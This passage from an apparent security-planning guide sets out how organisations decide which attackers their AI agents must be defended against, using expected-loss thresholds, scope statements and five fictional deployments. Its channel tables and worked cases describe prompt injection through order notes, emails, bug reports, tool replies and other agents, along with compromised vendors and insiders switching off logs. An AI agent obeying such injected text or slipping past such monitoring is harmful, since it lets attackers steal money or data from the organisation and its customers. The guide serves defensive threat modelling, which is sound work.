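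A defense on one channel does not protect the others. The Frontier Model Forum describes separate controls for separate channels. Some developers send outside connections through a directory of vetted tools, which helps against a malicious tool but not against a hostile email. Another design, CaMeL, converts the user's command into restricted code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that text in an email can't silently take over the command. This would protect the building firm's invoice assistant from a clever outsider. But a dishonest clerk gives the command himself, so CaMeL would restrain him only through whatever policies the firm had set.

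| Attacker the team has defended against | Weaker attacker | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster who rewrites injections in order notes | Customer who pastes a stock phrase in an order note | Yes |
| The same fraudster | Customer who pastes the phrase in the chat | Only by defences behind both channels, such as a refund limit |
| Spy who steals an administrator's login | The administrator | By a second approver for changes, but not by stronger logins |
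| Criminal who takes over the courier's systems | Dishonest courier | By checks on the tool itself, but not by asking how the courier protects its code |

A defence can also protect a channel against one attacker but not another. An analyst who reads every suspicious conversation may catch one patient fraudster, but can't keep up with ten thousand customers trying the same trick in an afternoon. Attackers' goals matter too, since defences that stop a spy from extracting data won't stop a bored customer from getting the agent to write a rude poem.

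*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the US research institute RAND, proposes five cumulative levels of security for the know-how behind AI models, matched to five levels of attacker. Some of this know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, which no amount of network security would prevent. A cumulative scale is therefore safe only if each level covers every kind of route by which the know-how could leak, and RAND's scale assumes this coverage. RAND lists 44 routes, in nine categories.

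A team that relies on coverage should still run at least one test as the weaker attacker. The test takes little effort and will show whether the team has overlooked a channel.

### Attackers who change their approach

Another objection is that attackers will move to whatever the organisation leaves undefended. The calculation treats each archetype's rate as fixed, but the decision about who is in scope may change the rates.

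Suppose the hotel chain's contract didn't exist and the retailer had left insiders out of scope, with an expected loss of at most $4,000 a year, then built good defences against targeted outsiders. If half of those outsiders bribed an employee instead, and bribery worked 80% of the time, the expected loss would rise by 0.025 × 0.8 × $4 million, or $80,000 a year. That exceeds the $60,000 that the defences were supposed to reduce. If only one in twenty turned to bribery, the increase would be $8,000.

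The team can only guess what share would switch, but it can calculate how large that share would have to be to change the decision. Here insiders would cross the $50,000 threshold if about 29% of the outsiders switched. The IAEA tells authorities to consider collusion between insiders and outsiders, and notes that attackers may apply for jobs to gain access.

However, attackers find it harder to change position than to change channel. A customer who fails in the chat can try email a minute later, but is unlikely to apply for a job at the company to get a $500 credit. The objection is therefore strongest for outsiders with a lot to gain. After choosing its defences, the team should redo the calculation for the archetypes it excluded. It should also favour defences that work on every channel, such as a limit enforced in the payment system.

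### How other fields draw the line

The nuclear industry sets which attackers are in scope with a design basis threat, which the IAEA defines as the attributes of the insiders and outsiders against whom a site designs and evaluates its protection. Authorities start from a national assessment of threats, look for attackers capable of causing unacceptable harm, and ask whether each has the motivation or intention to do so. They may exclude an attacker who has neither, but the IAEA urges caution before excluding a highly capable group only because it seems to lack a motive.

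Next, the authorities group the remaining attackers into types and adjust the attackers' assumed abilities for policy reasons and to suit particular sites. They tend to assume greater abilities when they are concerned about uncertain data, and may assume lesser ones because of cost.

The state has the main responsibility for attackers above the line, although the site's operator may have to help. A retailer has no such arrangement. The police may investigate a theft and an insurer may pay for it, but neither will stop it while it is happening. For every archetype it leaves out, the retailer should decide in advance who would respond, including who can switch off the agent at night.

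*Threat Assessment & Remediation Analysis (TARA)* (Wynn, Whitmore and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that the MITRE Corporation developed for defence systems. It assumes from the start that the adversary has the motivation, skills and resources to break in. Analysts then discard implausible attacks, score the rest and choose which to counter. The assumption is reasonable for a military network, but a retailer that adopted it would be deciding which attackers to defend against, the choice with the largest effect on its security budget, without looking at any evidence.

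AI developers have also decided which attackers to defend against, mainly to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. RAND's report on weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, gives them a scale of five security levels. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, explains that the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates how feasible each is for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations. RAND says its later framework for know-how sets out the protection that a given attacker would probably require, but leaves developers to decide which attacker to plan for.

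In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a standard called ASL-3, which included security measures to protect model weights against attackers not backed by a state. That month it also excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope, where before it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons. On weapons, the company was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards) than through theft. It also thought that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. The second reason is weaker, because it would take only one employee to steal them.

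The policy version that took effect in July 2026 no longer lists fixed controls for future models. It uses the ASL labels only for protections already in place, and Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For more capable models, the policy describes what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument must cover. The list of attackers grows with the potential harm, as it does in the retailer's calculation when the loss rises. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the argument must cover individuals and relatively small teams. If it could automate AI research, the argument must also cover teams backed by leading states and malicious employees, including the chief executive. The policy says this would probably require security close to RAND's fourth level. Anthropic presents these as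 recommendations for the whole industry and does not commit to following them unilaterally.

The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also leaves the choice to developers. Those who sign its safety and security chapter must set a security goal that names the attackers their measures are meant to withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders.

RAND, Anthropic and the EU code focus mainly on protecting models, while the retailer deploys an agent on a model it rents. The retailer has no weights to lose, and their scope limits don't settle whether it should worry about a customer who wants a $500 credit. It can still follow their example by naming the attackers it excludes and giving reasons that somebody else can check.

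### The scope statement

The scope statement records the decision on one page. The abilities it assumes attackers have need the most care, because testers will work from them. The IAEA advises choosing features that could realistically occur together, rather than combining the most extreme features of different attackers. An attacker with a spy's patience, an administrator's login and a supplier's access would defeat almost any agent, and testing against one would teach the team little. However, AI has made some combinations more realistic, such as one unskilled person making thousands of well-worded attempts.

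The retailer's statement might look like this.

**Deployment:** customer-service agent. **Approved by:** chief operating officer. **Threshold:** $50,000 a year. **Next review:** within 12 months.

| Archetype | Assumed abilities | Status | Reason | Tests | Owner | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted external attacker | Months of effort; rewrites injections with AI; may steal a staff login | In | $6,000 to $240,000 a year; reserves can't cover a $4 million loss | Injections by chat and email at each release; yearly break-in test | Head of security | Agent loses access to bank details |
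| Compromised vendor | Controls the shipping tool or the model; holds the supplier's keys | In | About 2% a year at up to $4 million, or $80,000 | Altered tool replies; check of what each key opens | Head of engineering | A supplier changes or reports a break-in |
| Malicious vendor | Same access; behaves well for months first | Out | Below 0.1% a year, which the owners accept; checks on the tool also apply | None of its own | Head of engineering | Staff want a tool from an open marketplace |
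| Insider | Can query the agent or edit its instructions; knows the checks; may work for an outsider | In | Hotel chain's contract | Unapproved change to instructions; request for forbidden bank details | Finance director | Contract ends; more than four people can edit |
| Opportunistic consumer-facing attacker | Stock phrases; AI rewording; many accounts; no stolen login | Conditional: out below 400 attempts a month | $1,000 a year | Monthly check that the payment system enforces the $500 limit | Customer-service manager | 400 attempts in a month; credit limit rises |

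The limit of 400 attempts a month comes from the formula. If 1% of attempts succeed and each success costs $500, opportunists making 10,000 attempts a year, or about 830 a month, would cost the retailer $50,000 a year. Setting the limit at less than half that monthly number gives the retailer time to react. The retailer should also decide now what to do when the limit is reached, such as requiring customers to log in before they can receive a credit. The IAEA recommends a similar arrangement, in which authorities define higher threat levels in advance and specify the extra measures for each.

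Each row needs one owner with the authority to spend money on it. The owner of an excluded archetype accepts any resulting loss on the organisation's behalf, so the job shouldn't go to a developer who would have extra work if the archetype came into scope. The people who run the agent, buy its tools and handle complaints should comment on a draft, but one named person should make the final decision.

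The statement also shows where the agent is weak. The IAEA treats design basis threats as sensitive information for the same reason. Anthropic, by contrast, published its exclusion of sophisticated insiders. This let outsiders criticise the reasoning, but it also let any such insider learn what the standard did not cover. The retailer could show the hotel chain the row on insiders and keep the rest confidential.

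### When to reopen the decision

The IAEA suggests reviewing threat statements every 12 to 18 months, and sooner after events such as an incident anywhere that changes the perceived threat, a change in law or responsibilities, or a change at the site that alters the possible consequences. An operator can also propose a review. A yearly review is a reasonable minimum for an AI agent too, but most of the important changes will happen between reviews.

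| Event | What it could change |
|---|---|
| An incident, or a credible report of attacks on similar agents | Attempts per year |
| A new channel, or a defence that fails its test | Chance of success, and possibly the list of candidates |
| New permissions, more sensitive data or a higher payment limit | Loss from one success |
| A new law or contract, or the end of an old one | What the organisation must include |
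| A fall in reserves or the loss of insurance | Which losses the organisation could survive |

After a routine model update, the team should reopen the decision only if the repeated tests change an input enough to matter, because a team that reconsidered every attacker each month would soon stop doing it properly. If a review changes nothing, the team should still record that result with its date and reasons.

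Somebody has to notice when one of these events occurs, and the manager who connects a new tool or raises a credit limit has probably never read the scope statement. The form for requesting either change should therefore include a question about whether the change affects any entry in the last column, and the answer should go to that row's owner before the change goes live.

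## Worked selections for five deployments

The five organisations below and their agents are fictional. In the tables, (a) marks an assumed number. Unmarked rates combine the Cyentia Institute's yearly chance of an incident in the sector with a share from Verizon's breach data. These rates cover every route into an organisation, so they are usually too high for a single agent.

Each threshold is the yearly cost of defending against one archetype divided by the share of losses that the defences prevent. That share is 60% (a) throughout.

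| Deployment | Sector | Yearly chance of an incident | Cost of defending | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's refund agent | Retail | 7.3% | $12,000 (a) | $20,000 |
| Benefits office's caseworker assistant | Public administration | 10.9% | $15,000 (a) | $25,000 |
| Software company's coding agent | Information | 8.4% | $30,000 (a) | $50,000 |
| Utility's maintenance planner | Utilities | 4.5% | $60,000 (a) | $100,000 |
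| Utility's billing assistant | Utilities | 4.5% | $15,000 (a) | $25,000 |

Two further assumptions keep the cases simple: no law or contract decides any of them in advance, and each organisation could survive its largest listed loss. Each assumed rate is an average over the values the team considers possible, so the team can compare the resulting loss with the threshold. Tests with higher and lower values come at the end.

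### The retailer's refund agent

The retailer sells shoes to the public. Customers write to its agent through chat, attach photos of damaged shoes and add notes to their orders. The agent also reads replies from a courier's tracking tool. The model's provider can change the model, and six employees can edit the agent's instructions. An attacker could use these channels to get a refund of up to $150 for shoes they keep, send a refund to the wrong card, or obtain customers' addresses.

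| Archetype | Successes a year | Loss each | Yearly loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted external attacker | 0.5 campaigns (a) | $50,000 (a) | $25,000 | In |
| Compromised vendor | 0.019 | $500,000 (a) | $9,500 | Out |
| Malicious vendor | 0.0004 at most | $500,000 (a) | $200 | Out |
| Insider | 0.05 (a) | $40,000 (a) | $2,000 | Out |
| Opportunistic consumer-facing attacker | 320, from 8,000 attempts (a) at 4% (a) | $100 (a) | $32,000 | In |

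Only the two vendor rates come from the sector figures. Retail's espionage rate of about 1.4% a year is not used, because spies would gain little from shoe orders. The targeted attacker here is a group that runs many accounts and keeps improving its refund requests. The insider rate is well above the 0.07% in retail breach data, because that data leaves out employees who approve refunds for their friends.

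The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario that could change the result for compromised vendors. A customer-support agent uses an outside company's scheduling component, which gets broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, uses account functions that should require a new check each time, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The retailer's assumed loss of $500,000 is realistic only if the courier's tool can't reach other systems like this. At a rate of 0.019, a loss above about $1.05 million would bring compromised vendors into scope.

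The **refund agent** must be defended against targeted external attackers and opportunists. Compromised vendors, malicious vendors and insiders are out of scope. The head of customer service is responsible for opportunists, and the head of security is responsible for the rest. The selection should be reopened if the refund limit rises, the courier's tool gains access to another system, or more than six people can edit the instructions.

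### The benefits office's caseworker assistant

Sixty caseworkers use this assistant to summarise claims, look up records and prepare payments. It reads documents that claimants upload, letters that staff scan, a shared folder of guidance, and the output of an outside company's document reader. The model's provider can update the model, and two administrators can edit the instructions. The assistant can change the bank account on a claim once a caseworker confirms.

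An attacker could redirect payments, get a false claim approved, or find the address of someone hiding from a violent partner. The harm to that person would not appear in the office's accounts, so the assumed losses include an allowance for it.

| Archetype | Successes a year | Loss each | Yearly loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted external attacker | 0.1 (a) | $600,000 (a) | $60,000 | In |
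| Compromised vendor | 0.02 (a) | $2 million (a) | $40,000 | In |
| Malicious vendor | 0.0005 at most | $2 million (a) | $1,000 | Out |
| Insider | 0.05 (a) | $400,000 (a) | $20,000 | Conditional: out until a confirmed case |
| Opportunistic consumer-facing attacker | 3, from 300 attempts (a) at 1% (a) | $2,000 (a) | $6,000 | Out |

The office estimates the insider rate as Gamma(1, 20), as if 20 similar offices had found one payment redirected by an employee, in total, in a year (a). The mean, 5% a year, is close to the sector's 4.8% rate for internal breaches only by coincidence. Privilege abuse accounts for only about 0.3 percentage points of that 4.8%. The office assumes a higher rate because an employee who redirects a payment steals money, and breach data mostly leaves out such thefts.

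Third parties played a part in 36% of the sector's breaches, which gives a yearly rate of 3.9%. Breaches that began with a software flaw can't be subtracted from this rate, as they were for retail, because Verizon attributes 40% of the sector's breaches to software flaws, more than the whole third-party share. The office instead assumes that about half of the 3.9% came from compromised suppliers.

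The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Benefit claims are sensitive, so this advice weighs against the deployment. The office could partly follow it by letting the assistant summarise claims but not change bank accounts. If that cut an insider's gain to $50,000 (a), the expected loss from insiders would fall to $2,500 a year.

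The **caseworker assistant** must defend against targeted external attackers and compromised vendors. Malicious vendors and opportunists are out of scope, and so are insiders until an insider case is confirmed. The deputy director owns this selection, which should be reopened if an employee misuses the assistant or if the assistant gains the power to approve claims.

### The software company's coding agent

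Eighty developers at a company use an agent that reads the company's code, writes changes and runs commands on their computers. The agent holds keys to the code repository and to the system that publishes the company's product.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What they could make the agent do |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' requests | 80 developers | Copy code, add a back door |
| Public bug reports | Anyone | Run a hidden command, reveal keys |
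| Web documentation | Anyone who runs a site it visits | The same |
| Software packages | Outside maintainers | Run hostile code with the agent's keys |
| Model updates | The model's provider | Write insecure code |
| Configuration | Five senior developers | Skip code review |

The sector figures put espionage breaches at 0.013 a year. The company adds 0.007 (a) for criminals who choose it for money.

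| Archetype | Successes a year | Loss each | Yearly loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted external attacker | 0.02 (a) | $4 million (a) | $80,000 | In |
| Compromised vendor | 0.01 (a) | $3 million (a) | $30,000 | Out |
| Malicious vendor | 0.005 (a) | $3 million (a) | $15,000 | Out |
| Insider | 0.0012 | $4 million (a) | $4,800 | Out |
| Opportunistic consumer-facing attacker | 1, from 200 attempts (a) at 0.5% (a) | $5,000 (a) | $5,000 | Out |

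The rate for malicious vendors is more than ten times what breach data would suggest, because developers can install packages from public registries, where a dishonest publisher can publish without a contract and often without a verified name.

The insider rate is the sector's yearly chance of a breach multiplied by 1.4%, the malicious-insider share of all breaches. It leaves out employees' use of unauthorised AI services because Verizon classes that as a non-malicious insider action. Verizon nevertheless found that source code was the type of data employees most often submitted to outside AI services.

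The **coding agent** deployment must defend against targeted external attackers, but not against compromised or malicious vendors, insiders, or opportunists. The head of engineering owns this selection and reopens it if a similar company reports an attack through a development tool, or if the agent can publish the product without a developer's approval.

### Two agents at one electric utility

The utility's two agents share an owner, a sector and a set of breach statistics, but little else.

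| | Maintenance planner | Billing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Proposes repair dates, orders parts | Explains bills, sets up payment plans, gives credits of up to $50 |
| Channels | Engineers' requests, sensor readings, work records, drawings, manufacturers' manuals, packages, model updates, configuration | Public chat, photos of meters, account notes, a payment company's tool, packages, model updates, configuration |
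| Who can write to them | 90 engineers, administrators and suppliers | Any member of the public, staff and suppliers |
| Harmful actions | Reveal drawings of substations, postpone an urgent repair | Give false credits, reveal a customer's account details |

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, offers guidance for agents like the planner. Operational technology means the systems that run physical equipment. CISA expects companies to use language models mainly on their business networks, sometimes with data exported from the equipment's network. It recommends pushing the data out of that network so that the AI system has no lasting connection into it. The planner works this way, so an attacker who controls it can't open a circuit breaker but can still read the drawings and mislead the engineers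 who plan repairs.

The guidance also shows why a spy would target the planner. CISA lists network diagrams, equipment inventories and schematics among the data that adversaries value highly and that stays useful for a long time. The planner has to collect such data to do its job, and having operational data in one place creates a further risk because attackers can use it to plan more precise damage.

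CISA's worked example gives less attention to attackers. It assesses an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. Its security requirements cover protection of the collected data, but an attacker might prefer to delay a replacement by persuading the planner that a failing transformer can wait.

Espionage breaches occur at a rate of about 0.032 a year in the sector, and the utility assumes that half of them would reach the planner's data. Verizon lists no third-party share for utilities, so the utility uses the 48% share for all sectors, which gives 0.022 a year. It assumes that half of these breaches came from compromised suppliers.

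| Archetype | Planner: successes a year × loss | Planner: result | Billing: successes a year × loss | Billing: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted external attacker | 0.016 (a) × $10 million (a) | $160,000, in | 0.006 (a) × $2 million (a) | $12,000, out |
| Compromised vendor | 0.011 (a) × $10 million (a) | $110,000, in | 0.011 (a) × $2 million (a) | $22,000, out |
| Malicious vendor | 0.0002 at most × $10 million (a) | $2,000, out | 0.0002 at most × $2 million (a) | $400, out |
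| Insider | 0.0014 at most × $10 million (a) | $14,000, out | 0.0014 at most × $2 million (a) | $2,800, out |
| Opportunistic consumer-facing attacker | No channel | Not a candidate | 1,000, from 20,000 attempts (a) at 5% (a), × $40 (a) | $40,000, in |

The billing assistant's main attackers are customers who want a credit. It holds no drawings and has no connection to anything that does, so the sector's full espionage rate overstates its risk. Applying that rate would give an expected loss of 0.032 × $2 million, or $64,000 a year, and put targeted attackers in scope. If the utility looked only at its sector, where espionage accounts for 71% of breaches, it would make this mistake and prepare both agents for spies.

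This contrast depends on keeping the agents separate. Customers often ask when an outage will end, and the utility may want the billing assistant to ask the planner. That would give the public an indirect channel to the planner, and a malicious instruction typed into the billing chat could arrive as a message from a trusted agent. Chu treats other agents as a separate class of actor for this reason. The utility could instead publish a list of outage dates for the billing assistant to read.

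CISA's guidance provides much of the test list for the planner's vendors. CISA tells operators to ask where a vendor hosts its models, whether the product can work without a continuous internet connection, and how to turn off its AI features. Vendors should also report any sign that the AI could give improper advice. If a vendor refuses to answer, the utility has a reason to raise its estimate.

The **maintenance planner** must defend against targeted external attackers and compromised vendors. The selection excludes malicious vendors and insiders, and opportunists were not candidates. The head of grid operations owns the selection, which should be reopened if the planner gains email, web access or a link to another agent.

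The billing assistant must defend against opportunists. Targeted external attackers, compromised vendors, malicious vendors and insiders are out of scope. The head of customer accounts owns this selection, which should be reopened if the credit limit rises, another supplier gains access to account data, or the assistant can reach engineering systems.

### Checking the lists against published threat models

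Published threat models can reveal channels and harms that a team has missed. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model at the bottom to the marketplace of agents at the top, and lists threats for each.

None of the five inventories lists the software that records what the agent does, which belongs to the evaluation and monitoring layer. Huang warns that an attacker could use compromised monitoring tools to steal data or hide malicious behaviour, and that logs can leak sensitive information. At the benefits office, the logs contain details from claimants' files, so a company that hosts the logs is another vendor to protect against.

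This gap could change a result at the utility. Compromised vendors come into scope for the billing assistant at a rate of 0.0125, only slightly above the assumed 0.011. An outside monitoring service that stored customers' account details might be enough to bring compromised vendors into scope. The utility could run the monitoring itself or remove the account details before sending the logs out.

Huang also lists hijacked computing power, which attackers can use to mine cryptocurrency. The software company had not thought of this, although its agent can run commands. Such thefts would not change its selection, because each involves a few thousand dollars (a).

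MAESTRO tells teams to rank threats by likelihood and impact but gives no rates, so it can't be used to confirm any of the assumed numbers. It also groups threats by part of the system rather than by attacker, so a team still has to work out whether a clerk, a customer or a supplier could carry out each one.

None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey evaluates attacks that begin in one session and take effect in another. If the caseworker assistant keeps notes between sessions, the office will have to write its own test for these attacks.

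### When the history changes

Each new piece of evidence below changes the estimate for one archetype, and the other estimates stay the same.

The benefits office has one incident in the assistant's first two years, in which a caseworker uses the assistant to redirect payments to a relative. The estimate of the yearly incident rate changes from Gamma(1, 20) to Gamma(2, 22), so its mean rises from 0.05 to 0.091 incidents a year. At a loss of $400,000 per incident, the expected cost rises from $20,000 to about $36,400 a year. That is above the $25,000 threshold, so the deployment must now defend against insiders.

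The office would need ten more years without an incident to bring the expected cost back down to $25,000. Unnoticed incidents would raise the estimate further. Chu points out that an agent's operator also controls its logging policy, so a dishonest administrator might switch the logs off. If the office notices only half of such thefts (a), its two years count as one, and the expected cost is about $38,100.

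The result depends heavily on the office's starting rate and the weight given to it. If the office had started with the 0.3% rate for privilege abuse from breach data, at the same weight of 20 years, the incident would have raised the average to 1.06 / 22, or 0.048, and the cost to about $19,300, so insiders would still be left out. They would also be left out if the office kept its 5% starting rate but gave it a weight of more than 70 years. Before it spends money on new defences, the office should ask similar offices how often their staff have redirected payments.

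**The software company hears of a malicious extension.** Suppose a company of similar size, whose developers use the same code editor, finds that one of its editor extensions has been stealing keys. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) describes a real attack through an extension in May 2026. An attacker copied about 3,800 internal code repositories from GitHub through an employee's computer that had a tampered version of the Nx Console extension.

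The extension's maker, Nx, traced the tampering to one contributor's computer. A week earlier, a routine update had installed a malicious package on that computer, as part of a wider attack on the TanStack family of packages. The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026) lists OpenAI, Mistral AI and Grafana Labs among the other companies affected by the TanStack attack. Nx was itself a victim, so the attack reached GitHub through a compromised vendor.

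The Nx Console attack matters to a company that runs an AI agent, even though Nx Console was not part of one. StepSecurity, which sells protection against such extensions, found that the malicious code looked for the settings file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An extension on a developer's computer may be able to read or change the agent's settings even if the agent never uses the extension. The company left extensions out of its channel table and should add them.

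Nx says the tampered version was available for 39 minutes, while StepSecurity cites an official advisory with a figure of about 11 minutes. A quarterly review of extensions would almost certainly have missed it, but requiring developers to wait a day before installing updates would probably have stopped it.

The company thinks there is a 50% chance (a) that the true rate for compromised vendors is 0.03 (a) a year rather than 0.01. Its new estimate is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.02. The expected loss doubles to $60,000, which brings compromised vendors into scope.

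The result would be different if the extension's publisher had been dishonest. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, Koi found that two editor extensions presented as AI assistants could collect up to 50 files at a time. Such news would raise the estimate for malicious vendors instead. If the company again saw a 50% chance that the rate had tripled, the estimate would rise from 0.005 to 0.01 and the expected loss to $30,000, so the company would still leave malicious vendors out of its selection. It therefore needs to find out who tampered with the extension before changing the selection.

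**The retailer has a quiet year with poor logging.** It finds about as many petty tricks as it expected, but no organised campaign. Its starting estimate of 0.5 campaigns a year is weighted as two years of data (a), so a year truly free of campaigns would update it to Gamma(1, 3). The expected loss would fall from $25,000 to about $16,700, and targeted attackers would drop out of scope.

However, the retailer's logs record each conversation separately and don't link accounts that belong to the same group. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' logs can be very large, repetitive and loosely structured, and that tools may act outside the monitored part of the system. The retailer runs 20 test campaigns from several accounts, and its staff notice four (a). The year therefore counts as 0.2 years. This gives Gamma(1, 2.2) and an expected loss of about $22,700, so targeted attackers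 stay in scope.

With only 20 tests, the share of campaigns that staff notice could be from about 6% to 44%. Targeted attackers would drop out of the selection only if that share were above 50%, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. A second quiet year with the same logs would still leave the expected loss at about $20,800. If the retailer first improved its logs enough for staff to notice 80% of campaigns, a quiet second year would reduce the expected loss to about $16,700, which would be low enough to justify no longer paying for the defences.

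**The utility receives new warnings.** RTO Insider (2026) reported in February that the security company Dragos blamed the group Electrum for a December 2025 cyberattack on Poland's electric grid. S&P Global reports that CISA warned utilities in April about Iranian affiliates who might exploit control systems. It also reports that CISA warned in July that Russian attackers were targeting vulnerable network devices in several sectors, including energy. Verizon's data stops before December 2025, so it can't include the Polish attack.

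None of these reports describes an attack on a planning agent. The utility sees a 50% chance (a) that its rate of targeted attacks has doubled, which raises the planner's estimate from 0.016 to 0.024 and the expected loss to $240,000. Targeted attackers were already in scope, so the utility doesn't need to settle the exact increase, but it may want to spend more on the defences. The warnings give no reason to change the billing assistant's selection.

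### Before and after, and what would reverse

Where the new history changed an estimate, the table gives the expected yearly loss before and after.

| Deployment | New history | Targeted external attacker | Compromised vendor | Malicious vendor | Insider | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Quiet year, poor logging | In, $25,000 → in, $22,700 | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Caseworker assistant | One insider incident in two years | In | In | Out | Conditional, $20,000 → in, $36,400 | Out |
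| Coding agent | Tampered extension at a similar company | In | Out, $30,000 → in, $60,000 | Out | Out | Out |
| Maintenance planner | New warnings about the sector | In, $160,000 → in, $240,000 | In | Out | Out | Not a candidate |
| Billing assistant | The same warnings | Out | Out | Out | Out | In |

Several of the final results would reverse after a modest change to one input.

| Final result | Input | Value used | Reverses if |
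|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent: targeted attackers in | Loss per campaign | $50,000 (a) | Below $44,000 |
| Refund agent: opportunists in | Chance of success | 4% (a) | Below 2.5% |
| Caseworker assistant: insiders in | Loss per theft | $400,000 (a) | Below $275,000 |
| Coding agent: compromised vendors in | Confidence that the rate has risen | 50% (a) | Below about 33% |
| Maintenance planner: compromised vendors in | Successes a year | 0.011 (a) | Below 0.010 |
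| Billing assistant: compromised vendors out | Successes a year | 0.011 (a) | Above 0.0125 |
| Billing assistant: opportunists in | Chance of success | 5% (a) | Below about 3.1% |

The exclusions are more reliable than the inclusions. With the new history taken into account, ten archetypes are in scope across the five deployments. All ten would drop out if every rate were a third as high, but only three would be added if every rate were three times as high: compromised vendors for the refund agent, and compromised vendors and targeted attackers for the billing assistant. Malicious vendors would still be excluded everywhere, although their expected loss for the coding agent would be $45,000, close to the $50,000 threshold.

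The assumption that defences prevent 60% of losses matters just as much, because it sets every threshold. If they prevented only 30%, the thresholds would double and eight of the ten archetypes would fall out of scope, leaving only targeted attackers on the caseworker assistant and on the maintenance planner. The other eight would be just as dangerous, but defending against them would cost more than it saved. The organisations would do better to limit what their agents can do, for example by lowering the refund limit or stopping the caseworker assistant from changing bank accounts.
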